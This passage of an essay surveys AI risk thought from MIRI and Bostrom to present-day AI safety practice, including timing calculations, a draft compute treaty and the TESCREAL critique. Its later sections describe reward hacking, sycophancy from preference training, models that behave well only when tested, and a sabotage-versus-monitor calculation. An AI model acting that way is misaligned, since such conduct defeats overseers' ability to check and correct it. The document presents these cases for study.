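By 2016 Karnofsky was directing grants at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell, and considered AI risk an outstanding cause. He explained the reversal in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that the relevant experts had strong arguments against the institute and weren't bothering to state them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013 he met people who worked in AI, and got the impression that their colleagues were largely uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed it, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore it or criticize it harshly. But Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky did not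 find the published criticisms compelling, and concluded that the experts he had been deferring to did not exist.

He also became less confident about tools. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Neural networks were much harder to inspect than he had expected, so a tool might be unable to show its reasoning.

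These are good reasons to take the problem seriously, but they don't show that MIRI could solve it. Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. Each year of the last grant was worth about seven times the institute's 2009 budget. According to Clearer Thinking, Karnofsky now works on Anthropic's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, so he too has joined a company that builds AI.

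### The charge of insularity

Karnofsky suspected that the institute chose its staff, and the critics it listened to, from people who already shared its views. He thought it explained away disagreement by assuming that other people were less rational. The fellows' programme gives his complaint some support, because it reportedly rewarded fellows for writing what LessWrong readers already liked. A commenter who had offered to help run the institute wrote that it awarded fellows points for conference papers and for votes on LessWrong, but none for administrative work or for finding ways to improve the organisation.

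In the best-known case, in July 2010, a LessWrong member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years. He later said that he had not believed the argument, but objected to anyone publishing an idea they thought could harm its readers. The ban made the post famous and gave outsiders the impression that members took the threat seriously.

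Members often made such criticisms themselves. One complained that Muehlhauser's history of AI risk treated Yudkowsky as a great historical figure, and said this was why people accused them of worshipping him. Many praised Karnofsky's assessment warmly, and one called him the type of person the institute desperately needed to hire. Another asked how often the institute was ignoring the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers, if it had also ignored standard advice on running a charity. A closed cult would be unlikely to have hosted this discussion, though readers could welcome a critic without changing their beliefs.

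### The mathematics of trustworthy machines

MIRI now did the research it had been recruiting for. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said his next task was to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps posting a first draft on Facebook. Paul Christiano, who later led work on AI alignment at OpenAI, was developing a result from the first workshop. In 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out a technical agenda with three aims: making machines reason reliably, accept correction, and learn what people value.

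One problem on the agenda was Vingean reflection, or trust in a more intelligent successor:

1. A cautious AI will switch on a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe.
2. It cannot predict those actions one by one, because the successor is more intelligent. It knows only that the successor will act once it has proved an action safe.
3. It therefore needs to prove that whatever the successor proves is true.
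4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out if both machines use the same axioms. A consistent system of this kind cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable.

The AI could still trust a successor that used weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. This was a serious obstacle for an institute that had promised in 2004 not to start a dangerous project without a proof that it would turn out well.

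MIRI's best-known result concerned uncertainty about mathematics. A program that has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi should give each possible digit a probability of 10 per cent, but ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues described a method that treats probabilities as prices in a market, much like Hanson's idea futures. Imaginary traders bet on which mathematical statements will turn out to be true, and the method sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The prices eventually become reasonable probabilities, often long before anyone has a proof, but the method is far too slow for practical use.

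Both lines of work concerned idealised reasoners, while the AI companies were training neural networks that nobody could describe in axioms. Tallinn had hoped for something more practical. In an exchange with Karnofsky published by GiveWell (2011), he suggested "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut a machine down if it behaved unexpectedly.

MIRI started new lines of research in 2017 and decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private by default, in case they helped people build dangerous AI. Outsiders could no longer judge most of the work, which made Karnofsky's complaint about feedback harder to answer. In December 2020 Soares, by then executive director, announced that the newer research had largely failed and that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. His verdict did not cover the older agenda, parts of which Garrabrant and others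 continued. That agenda had not produced a design for a safe machine either.

In 2012 Karnofsky predicted that the institute's theory would most likely end up irrelevant. He was largely right, although he later changed his mind about the danger of advanced AI. MIRI's leaders still believed in the danger but no longer expected research to remove it in time, and by January 2024 they were calling for an international halt to its development.

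## Speed up or halt: the dispute over timing

MIRI's leaders wanted a worldwide ban on the development of advanced AI, but they hoped that humanity would eventually build a superintelligence. Nick Bostrom, who had made existential risk an academic subject, published a paper in 2026 that often favours hurrying towards superintelligence. Both sides hoped for much the same future, but they differed over how dangerous superintelligence would be, how quickly research could make it safer, and whose lives to count.

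### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives humanity fails to create while it stays on Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. Machinery around one star might perform 10⁴² calculations per second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could run 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷, or 10³⁸, simulated minds at once. If each lives for a century, a century of delay means 10³⁸ lives are never lived. Even if each star supported only ten billion biological humans instead of simulated minds, the loss would be more than ten trillion lives per second.

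This looks like an argument for the greatest possible haste, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay costs very little of the future, while extinction costs all of it. If *P* is the chance that humanity survives to settle space, *L* is how long it could then flourish and *d* is the delay, the expected value is roughly

*P* × (*L* − *d*).

If *L* is a billion years, raising *P* from 99 to 100 per cent is worth a delay of 10 million years, and raising it from 49 to 50 per cent is worth 20 million. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should minimise existential risk and hardly worry about speed.

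That conclusion depends on counting a life that never begins as a loss. Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, which counts only people who exist or will exist anyway. On that view, speed becomes important again because it affects whether people now alive survive long enough to enjoy the benefits. He said much the same in his 2014 book, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of it. His latest paper adds a calculation, but he had stated its central idea 23 years earlier, though Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls the paper a "striking evolution" in his thinking.

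### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compared superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumed that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live for about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the machine kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

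(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If medicine adds only 20 years, the limit drops to 33 per cent.

This first calculation compares building the machine now with never building it. Bostrom then asked how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. His answer was

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe today and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after superintelligence are *m*₀ (1/40, or 2.5 per cent) and *m*₁ (1/1,400, or 0.07 per cent). If the formula gives zero or less, the best choice under the model is to launch immediately.

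Rearranging the formula gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile, (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The starting risk affects how long it takes to reach that level, but not the level itself.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when the risk is at or below | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
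| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom printed 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A reader who recreated his results pointed out the mistake in the LessWrong discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the formula gives the corrected figure.

Bostrom also tried other assumptions, but none produces a long delay when the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Discounting the value of future years by 3 per cent a year lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life afterwards is also twice as good, people should launch immediately. If each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before, they should wait 1.1 years.

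The death rate makes more difference. Bostrom spread the risk of death evenly across people's remaining 40 years, so 2.5 per cent of people die every year from the start. But he also puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8 per cent of the people alive. Most people die late in life, so fewer would die during a short delay than his model assumes. Using 0.8 per cent in the formula lengthens the eight-month wait to about 11 years. The exact wait would be a little shorter, because the death rate rises as the present population ages.

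Counting future generations lengthens the wait further. If the aim is for humanity to survive, the danger of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1 per cent a year, substituting it for *m*₀ and dropping *m*₁ gives a wait of 29 years and a risk at launch of 0.9 per cent. At 0.5 per cent a year, the wait is 14 years and the risk at launch is 4.5 per cent. Binder (2021) made a similar comparison in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more risk.

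Even partly selfish people could prefer a long delay. The reader who found the misprint also asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the eight-month case, their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to about 1,008. They would wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 to about 6 per cent.

### When to pause

Bostrom thought the best time to pause was after developers could build a general AI but before they used it widely. Until then, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will still apply. Once they have the general AI, they can test it, watch it as they slowly increase its abilities, and use it to help with the research. He expected safety research to progress very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and much more slowly after that.

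He therefore recommended pausing for months or a few years at that point and, in many cases, moving faster beforehand, advice he summarised as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also advised developers to set the date according to test results rather than in advance. However, the tests he modelled were weak. A system with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe would pass 90 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent risk would pass 80 per cent of the time, so a single pass would hardly distinguish them.

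The advice assumes that somebody will be able to stop at the right moment. A developer with a clear lead could use it up on extra precautions, which Bostrom liked because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he thought that any current lead was only a few months. Governments could impose a longer pause, and he listed many ways in which that might go wrong:

- It comes too early, and people refuse to pause again when it would help.
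- It exempts national security, so the work moves to the military.
- Some countries continue in secret.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
- A temporary ban becomes permanent.

One reader worried about endless postponement. If the formula gives a wait of three years, people could consult it again a year later and get three years again. This doesn't happen in the basic model, because the acceptable risk stays the same while the actual risk falls, so a year later the answer is two years. Bostrom did fear that postponement could be endless if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

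### Objections to the surgery comparison

Surgeons ask for the patient's consent, and Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thought that anyone creating a superintelligence should likewise have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He criticised Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and suspected that most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of extinction by 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to the age of 1,000.

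People also want things that years of healthy life cannot measure. On LessWrong, the researcher Jan Kulveit gave the examples of wanting their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom had argued that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since the young want their grandparents to live as much as the old want their grandchildren to. But his argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

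Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of a sociopath who will kill anyone to survive. He argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to stake humanity's future on very slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse the view as a complete morality, but that it might deserve some votes in a "moral parliament" of competing theories. He added that governments care far more about their present citizens than about people who might live millions of years from now. That is true, but a government can care less about future people and still mind if there are none.

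Another reader noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can mean the expected share of humanity that dies. Killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years would then also count as a gain in the first calculation. Most people would find this monstrous, but anyone who cares about future generations should think a 97 per cent chance of killing everybody is even worse, because the first plan at least leaves survivors. Bostrom answered that the calculation shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable. He also saw a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to continue.

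The average also doesn't show who benefits. If only 3,000 billionaires received the treatment, it would raise average life expectancy by about four and a half hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking. Bostrom discussed differences between people, but mainly in how urgently they need the treatment. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst off usually favours an earlier launch.

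Several readers asked why Bostrom had left out cryonics, which the Extropians had embraced as their answer to dying too soon. If frozen patients can be revived, people who die during a pause may not be lost. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but he noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. Ageing research might provide a stronger reason to wait. He wrote that if people knew ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it could make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence.

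### MIRI's case for a halt

In its strategy update of January 2024, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders wanted governments to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI by international agreement. Yudkowsky's views had changed greatly since 2000, when his rule of Nonsuppression was not to restrict other people's technologies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made their case to the general public in September 2025, in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that engineers grow modern AI through training and do not design its goals, so a system that behaves well in training may pursue quite different goals once it has more options. They compared this to humans, who evolved to seek energy-rich food but invented calorie-free sweeteners. If such a system became far more capable than people, they argued, it would use the world's resources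 for its own goals, and people would not get a second chance.

Bostrom says the ban's advocates want it to cover advanced AI, the computers needed for it, and research into better algorithms, with no end date. During the ban, researchers genetically enhanced to have extraordinary intelligence might work out how to build a superintelligence safely. In 1999, Yudkowsky had dismissed enhancing human intelligence as too slow.

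Members of MIRI's technical governance team turned the idea into a draft treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a coalition led by the United States and China, with limits on the total number of calculations used to train a model:

| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
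| Training with more than 10²⁴ calculations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ calculations | Allowed under supervision |
| Owning more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips | Registration and monitoring |
| Research that would make superintelligence easier to build | Prohibited |

The upper limit of 10²⁴ calculations is about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. An H100 chip performs up to about 10¹⁵ of the relevant calculations per second. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach the limit, so inspectors who watched every larger cluster would have time to notice a violation. The ban on research is necessary because better algorithms achieve more with the same computing power. If efficiency tripled every year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ calculations would achieve as much as one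 of 2.7 × 10²⁵ would have achieved at the start. Enforcing a research ban is much harder than counting chips, because people can do research with a notebook.

Bostrom replied to the book's title that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because people now alive will die of something else. Yet his formula supports a long halt on assumptions close to MIRI's. If the risk is 99 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the formula gives a wait of 35.5 years. If research makes no progress, the result is never to launch. Someone who counts only existing lives could therefore side with MIRI if they accepted its estimate of the danger.

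Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has questioned that estimate. He wrote in an essay that people who do not build AI systems every day misjudge how often "clean-sounding stories" about them turn out to be wrong. That is as much a reason to doubt confident predictions of safety as confident predictions of extinction. Häggström replied that if Amodei's experience shows why the danger is smaller, Amodei should explain his reasoning in detail.

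The other serious objection to a halt is that enforcing it could require a dangerous concentration of power. A defender of a pause answered on LessWrong that governments already control nuclear material without a global dictatorship, and that large data centres are currently no harder to control. The comparison weakens if dangerous models can eventually run on ordinary computers. MIRI's low limits are meant to delay this, but they would also require inspectors to watch a wider range of people.

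### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022 as a reaction against the effective altruists who worried about AI. Its best-known founder posted as Beff Jezos. In December 2023, *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had started the chip company Extropic.

The founders' *Notes on e/acc Principles and Tenets* (2022) starts from thermodynamics. The physicist Jeremy England had proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of it. Verdon and his co-writers extended this to life, intelligence and markets, which they saw as increasingly effective ways of capturing energy. They concluded that people should work with this tendency by helping civilisation to grow, use more energy and create more intelligence. They said that, unlike transhumanists, they had no particular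 attachment to biological minds.

Their politics resembled the early Extropians'. They trusted markets to find good uses for technology and opposed central control of AI because they expected such control to benefit governments and large companies. The investor Marc Andreessen praised them in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) and wrote that any slowing of AI would cause deaths. Bostrom had argued the same, but Andreessen, unlike him, did not weigh those deaths against the ones a failed AI would cause.

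But a physical tendency does not show what is good. A forest fire dissipates energy faster than the forest does, but that is not a reason to start one. The argument is also weak as a call to action, because if physics guarantees the growth of intelligence, the movement is unnecessary, and if it doesn't, people can choose something else.

Accelerationists can fall back on the argument that societies that grow will outcompete those that refuse to. This is a more serious claim, but it is about who will survive, not whether their world will be worth living in. Bostrom used similar reasoning in 2002 to describe a disaster in which minds that only work displace all the others. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a compromise he called "d/acc", which meant accelerating mainly defensive and decentralising technologies. This is close to Bostrom's differential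 technological development.

In 2023 Max More argued against calls to pause AI development. His argument follows from his Proactionary Principle, under which people should count the benefits they lose by restricting a technology. Unlike the accelerationists, he wanted those benefits for human beings.

### Machines as rightful successors

Some people would not consider it a failure if machines replaced humanity. Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children", and in a 2023 talk the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity instead of resisting it. According to Elon Musk, the Google co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist" for wanting to protect humans from digital minds. Musk has cited that disagreement as one of his reasons for helping to found OpenAI.

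The best case for succession starts from a principle the World Transhumanist Association accepted in 1998, that a mind's moral importance does not depend on what it is made of. If machines could lead richer lives than humans, a world full of them might contain more of what makes life valuable. The case also draws on an analogy with parents, who expect their children to outlive them and hold different values.

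But the principle gives machines moral standing without taking it away from humans. Parents do not normally agree to let their children kill them. Nobody knows whether an advanced machine would have experiences, and if machines without experiences replaced humans, nothing would matter to anyone. Häggström notes that Bostrom does not side with the supporters of succession. In Bostrom's calculation, a future in which machines flourish after killing everyone counts as a total loss.

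Even people who welcome succession have a reason to go slowly, because some successors would be much better than others. One LessWrong reader, considering that other civilisations might exist in the universe, compared releasing an uncontrolled AI to bringing an antisocial child to a birthday party instead of first teaching the child to behave. Bostrom replied that speed might matter too, since a civilisation that waits too long may collapse before producing any successor.

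## How these strategies compare with AI safety work today

Supporters of a halt and people who welcome machine successors argue mainly about systems that nobody has built, whereas much of AI safety (research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm) now concerns systems that companies already sell. After 2014 the field grew from the concern of a few charities into a branch of machine learning. AI companies now have their own safety teams, and government institutes test the companies' products.

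### From a bestseller to a research field

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* put the older communities' arguments into a form that academics could discuss. It combined Yudkowsky's point that great intelligence does not guarantee good goals with Omohundro's point that almost any advanced AI would protect itself and gather resources. A machine could therefore be dangerous without any hostility towards people, and its good behaviour while it was weak would be little evidence of how it would behave once it was powerful.

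Altman, Musk, Thiel and Bill Gates endorsed Bostrom's book. Fisher and Severini examined where its dates came from. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's forecasts and relied on surveys of experts, who thought human-level machines likely by the middle of the century. In the more recent survey, only 31 per cent of those invited replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. Fisher and Severini concluded that singularitarian expectations had probably re-entered the book through the survey. They did not show that a broader sample would have given later dates, but the survey is weak evidence for its dates.

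In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tallinn helped found, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the safe development of AI. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) calls the conference a landmark. The open letter that followed asked for AI to be safe and beneficial and came with a list of research topics. More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, and people who did not expect a superintelligence could do so comfortably. OpenAI opened in December 2015, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell leads at Berkeley, opened in August 2016. In January 2017 a second conference, at Asilomar in California, produced principles that several thousand AI researchers signed.

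The research topics also became more practical. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which took a cleaning robot as its example:

- *Side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- *Reward hacking.* It earns its reward for seeing no mess by covering the mess up.
- *Oversight.* It cannot ask its owner about every object it might throw away.
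- *Exploration.* It tries out new ways of mopping, but should not try them on an electrical socket.
- *New surroundings.* Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

A student could work on any of these with ordinary software and measure the results. MIRI's 2014 agenda had included the question of how an ideal reasoner could trust its successor, which few machine-learning researchers knew how to approach.

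The AI safety field was still small in 2021. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) described it as a young community with no conference of its own. According to the paper, fairness researchers worried about inequality and robotics researchers about accidents, while safety researchers worried about extinction and seldom examined society except where humanity's survival was at stake.

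In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking papers on AI ethics. Because the conferences also nearly tripled in size, the number of safety papers grew from about 35 a year to about 1,290.

Governments became involved in 2023. That May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement warning that AI might cause human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, signed it. Fisher and Severini report that less than two weeks later António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, called for action and said the developers themselves were sounding the loudest alarm. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November. Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from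 their names, and Britain's is now the AI Security Institute.

### Training a model and looking inside it

The Singularity Institute wanted to write a benevolent goal into a machine. Companies train the behaviour they want instead. They first teach a language model to predict text, which gives it a great deal of knowledge but no dependable way of behaving. A common method of adjusting it has four steps:

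1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person, or another model that follows written principles, chooses the better one.
3. Engineers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score.
4. They adjust the first model until its answers score higher.

The reward model usually turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

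Equal scores mean an even chance that people prefer A. A one-point lead for A raises that chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent.

This method only requires people to recognise a good answer, not define one, which avoids much of the difficulty Yudkowsky faced in *Creating Friendly AI*. But the scores reflect what people choose, even when another answer is more accurate. If people prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one 60 per cent of the time, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points higher, and a model trained only to maximise its score would flatter them every time. Yudkowsky's hypothetical machine that covered the solar system with smiley faces had the same fault.

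The method also needs judges who can tell good work from bad, and such judges become harder to find as the work becomes more advanced. One remedy is to have a second model criticise the answer, so that the judge only has to follow an argument. Yudkowsky's objection to Karnofsky's tools applies here, because a model that is rewarded for convincing people may learn to convince them of things that are false.

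Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model is computing instead of judging only its answers. This is difficult because a network uses the same artificial neurons for many unrelated ideas. They train another network to break each pattern of activity into a few "features" from a list that may contain millions. They guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it, then strengthen or weaken it to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began describing itself as the bridge.

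In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted a readable log of an AI's thoughts, but his version needed the AI's help to build it. Today's interpretability methods work on models that nobody designed to be readable, though they recover only part of what the models compute. A feature that responds to deception may respond equally to a novel about a liar, so its activation does not establish that the model is lying.

### Tests, thresholds and safety cases

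Karnofsky complained in 2012 that nobody could test the Singularity Institute's theory as the work progressed. Today's researchers have plenty to test, and Silva found that 94 per cent of safety papers rely on automated measurements. Researchers test AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and for bad behaviour, such as lying about whether a task is finished.

A model that passes every test may still fail in use. If it passes *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300 trials the limit is 1 per cent, which would still allow 10,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million conversations a day. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A model that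 can recognise a test might behave well only during tests, and more trials of the same kind would not reveal that.

Large developers describe how they intend to act on the results in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks or responsible scaling policies. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, the level at which it becomes serious, and the safeguards a model at that level requires. According to Silva, the frameworks differ on the surface but focus on the same three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and loss of control over the AI itself. Most have no such threshold for racial or other discrimination. Silva mentions two exceptions, NVIDIA's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and refers such cases to an ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers harm from ordinary use.

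A safety case combines the evidence into a written argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. AI researchers borrowed the practice from industries such as nuclear power. A developer can argue that the model is too weak to cause a disaster, or that other safeguards would stop it if it tried. Researchers who make the second argument assume that the model may be hostile and look for ways to use it anyway.

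Suppose a monitoring program catches 90 per cent of an AI model's attempts at sabotage, and serious damage requires three attempts to go unnoticed. If the program's mistakes are independent, the model succeeds one time in a thousand. If a disguise that works once works every time, the model succeeds one time in ten. Developers can narrow this range by asking a team of people or a second model to play the saboteur. These tests are more informative than Yudkowsky's AI box experiments because developers can repeat them thousands of times, but developers learn only about saboteurs no more capable than the ones they used.

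### What the field kept and what it dropped

| Strategy | Expected danger | Who should build AI | Method | Delay | Future hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians | Ageing, death and restrictive governments | Anyone, in a free market | Trial and error | Against | Endless life, then uploading |
| Singularity Institute, 2000 | War fought with nanotechnology | A small private team | A seed AI, built quickly | Against | A superintelligence finds the right morality |
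| Singularity Institute, 2004 | A superintelligence with the wrong goals | A small private team | Theory first, then proof | Its own project would wait | What humanity would want if it knew more |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Many kinds of existential disaster | Builders who take thorough precautions | Analysis of risks | Slow the dangerous technologies | A posthuman civilisation |
| Kurzweil | Misuse of self-copying machines | Companies and researchers | Study of the brain, faster hardware | Only for narrowly defined products | People merged with machines |
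| Hanson | Poverty for people who own nothing | Many competing firms | Copying brains | Against | A much richer world, mostly of uploads |
| Goertzel | Careless builders and secretive elites | An open community | Teaching simple AIs by example | Later, if experiments call for it | A choice between staying human and surpassing it |
| AI safety in 2026 | Weapons, hacking and loss of control | Mostly large companies, with outside checks | Training, inspection and tests | Disputed | No shared view |

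The last row describes a field whose members agree on much less than the older groups did. A researcher can spend a career on reward hacking without wanting to live forever or settle the galaxy, and may not expect superintelligence.

AI safety researchers still worry that a machine's goals may differ from its makers', and trained models have made this problem easier to study. Earlier writers had to imagine a machine that pleased its judges without doing what they meant. Researchers can now deliberately produce examples of this behavior and test whether a remedy works.

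AI safety work also kept Good's intelligence explosion, at least as a possibility to watch for. Several companies test how much of their own research a model can do, since a model that could do all of it could build a better model, which could then do the same. Serious evidence suggests that this feedback loop may be weak. Fisher and Severini cite economists who found that research productivity in the United States halves about every 13 years, so research effort must double in that time to maintain the same rate of progress. In Yudkowsky's terms, each improvement may trigger less than one more of similar size. But the economists measured human research. AI could add research effort much faster than a growing population of scientists does, and the result would then depend on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

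The plan for a small team to design a benevolent mind from first principles has largely disappeared. Nobody produced the theory it needed, neural networks improved without one, and training the largest networks costs far more than a charity could raise. The Singularity Institute planned for its engineers to explain every part of the design of Elisson, its seed AI, to the machine itself. Engineers today could not explain every part of their models, so they have to find out what goals training has produced, whereas Yudkowsky expected to choose the goals and then preserve them.

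This change gave researchers something to measure, but not the guarantee the institute had hoped for, a theory that would hold however intelligent the machine became. Training depends on human judgement, and tests show only how a model behaves now, so neither provides that guarantee. Soares and Yudkowsky consider this a reason to stop developing more advanced AI. Many other safety researchers hope to extend the methods step by step, using each generation of models to help check the next.

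Even the boundaries of the field are somewhat unclear. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition of AI safety as any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find it appealing, but at odds with how many people in the field talk about their work. A study of racial bias in hiring software would qualify under this definition, though it would count as ethics in Silva's study.

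### From an institute's promise to company policy

A company's safety framework resembles the Singularity Institute's 2004 promise, since both make a dangerous step conditional. The institute required proof that its project would turn out well, which it never had. A company requires test results and safeguards that it considers sufficient. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, and Silva objects that they draw them up internally, without consulting the people their products affect.

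Two of the three dangers in the frameworks, weapons and hacking, also have little to do with the institute's fears. They come mainly from people misusing an AI that does as they ask, and a perfectly obedient AI would make them worse. A company has reasons to prevent such misuse even if an intelligence explosion never happens, because governments could punish it and customers could leave. This part of company policy is closer to Bostrom's 2002 list, which ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, than to Friendly AI.

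Loss of control is the institute's subject, and some of the people who brought it into the companies came from these earlier communities. Legg spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Karnofsky criticised the institute at length before joining Anthropic. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) quotes a New York Times profile of Amodei, which describes how in 2007, just after reading *The Singularity Is Near*, he told a friend visiting him at Princeton that the singularity could arrive within their lifetimes.

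People who share this expectation still have to explain why a company that fears superhuman AI should build it. A common answer is that someone will build it anyway. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) traces that idea through two corporate essays on AGI. One passage arranges human history as a series of named ages, with AI as the next. Another describes AI as carrying humanity to where it "was already headed". The paper argues that this kind of history hides the decisions particular companies and investors made to bring AI about.

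Fisher and Severini add that the belief can help make itself true. If a company expects a transformation and thinks whoever gets there first will gain the most, it will hurry, and its rivals will hurry in response. Yudkowsky reasoned similarly in 1999, when he wanted to finish an AI before others developed nanotechnology. MIRI now rejects this reasoning because it thinks governments could stop the race.

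### The TESCREAL argument

Some critics think the companies and their safety researchers share an outlook as well as a few former colleagues. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, call this outlook TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the two came up with the acronym while writing a paper together, because listing several of these movements for each person they named, such as Bostrom, became unmanageable.

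*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises a paper that Gebru and Torres published in *First Monday* in 2024. They asked why so many organisations were trying to build AGI, and traced the ambition in three ways.

The seven movements have many members in common, and Gebru and Torres place Altman and Musk in several of them. Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years.

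Gebru and Torres say that Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Altman, Andreessen, Buterin, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried have together put tens of billions of dollars into these movements. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page of supporting material, cites a single gift of $665 million to the Future of Life Institute.

The third link was shared ideas. On this account, all seven movements promise a technological paradise and warn of a technological apocalypse, and the same small group of experts is supposed to decide what happens in either case.

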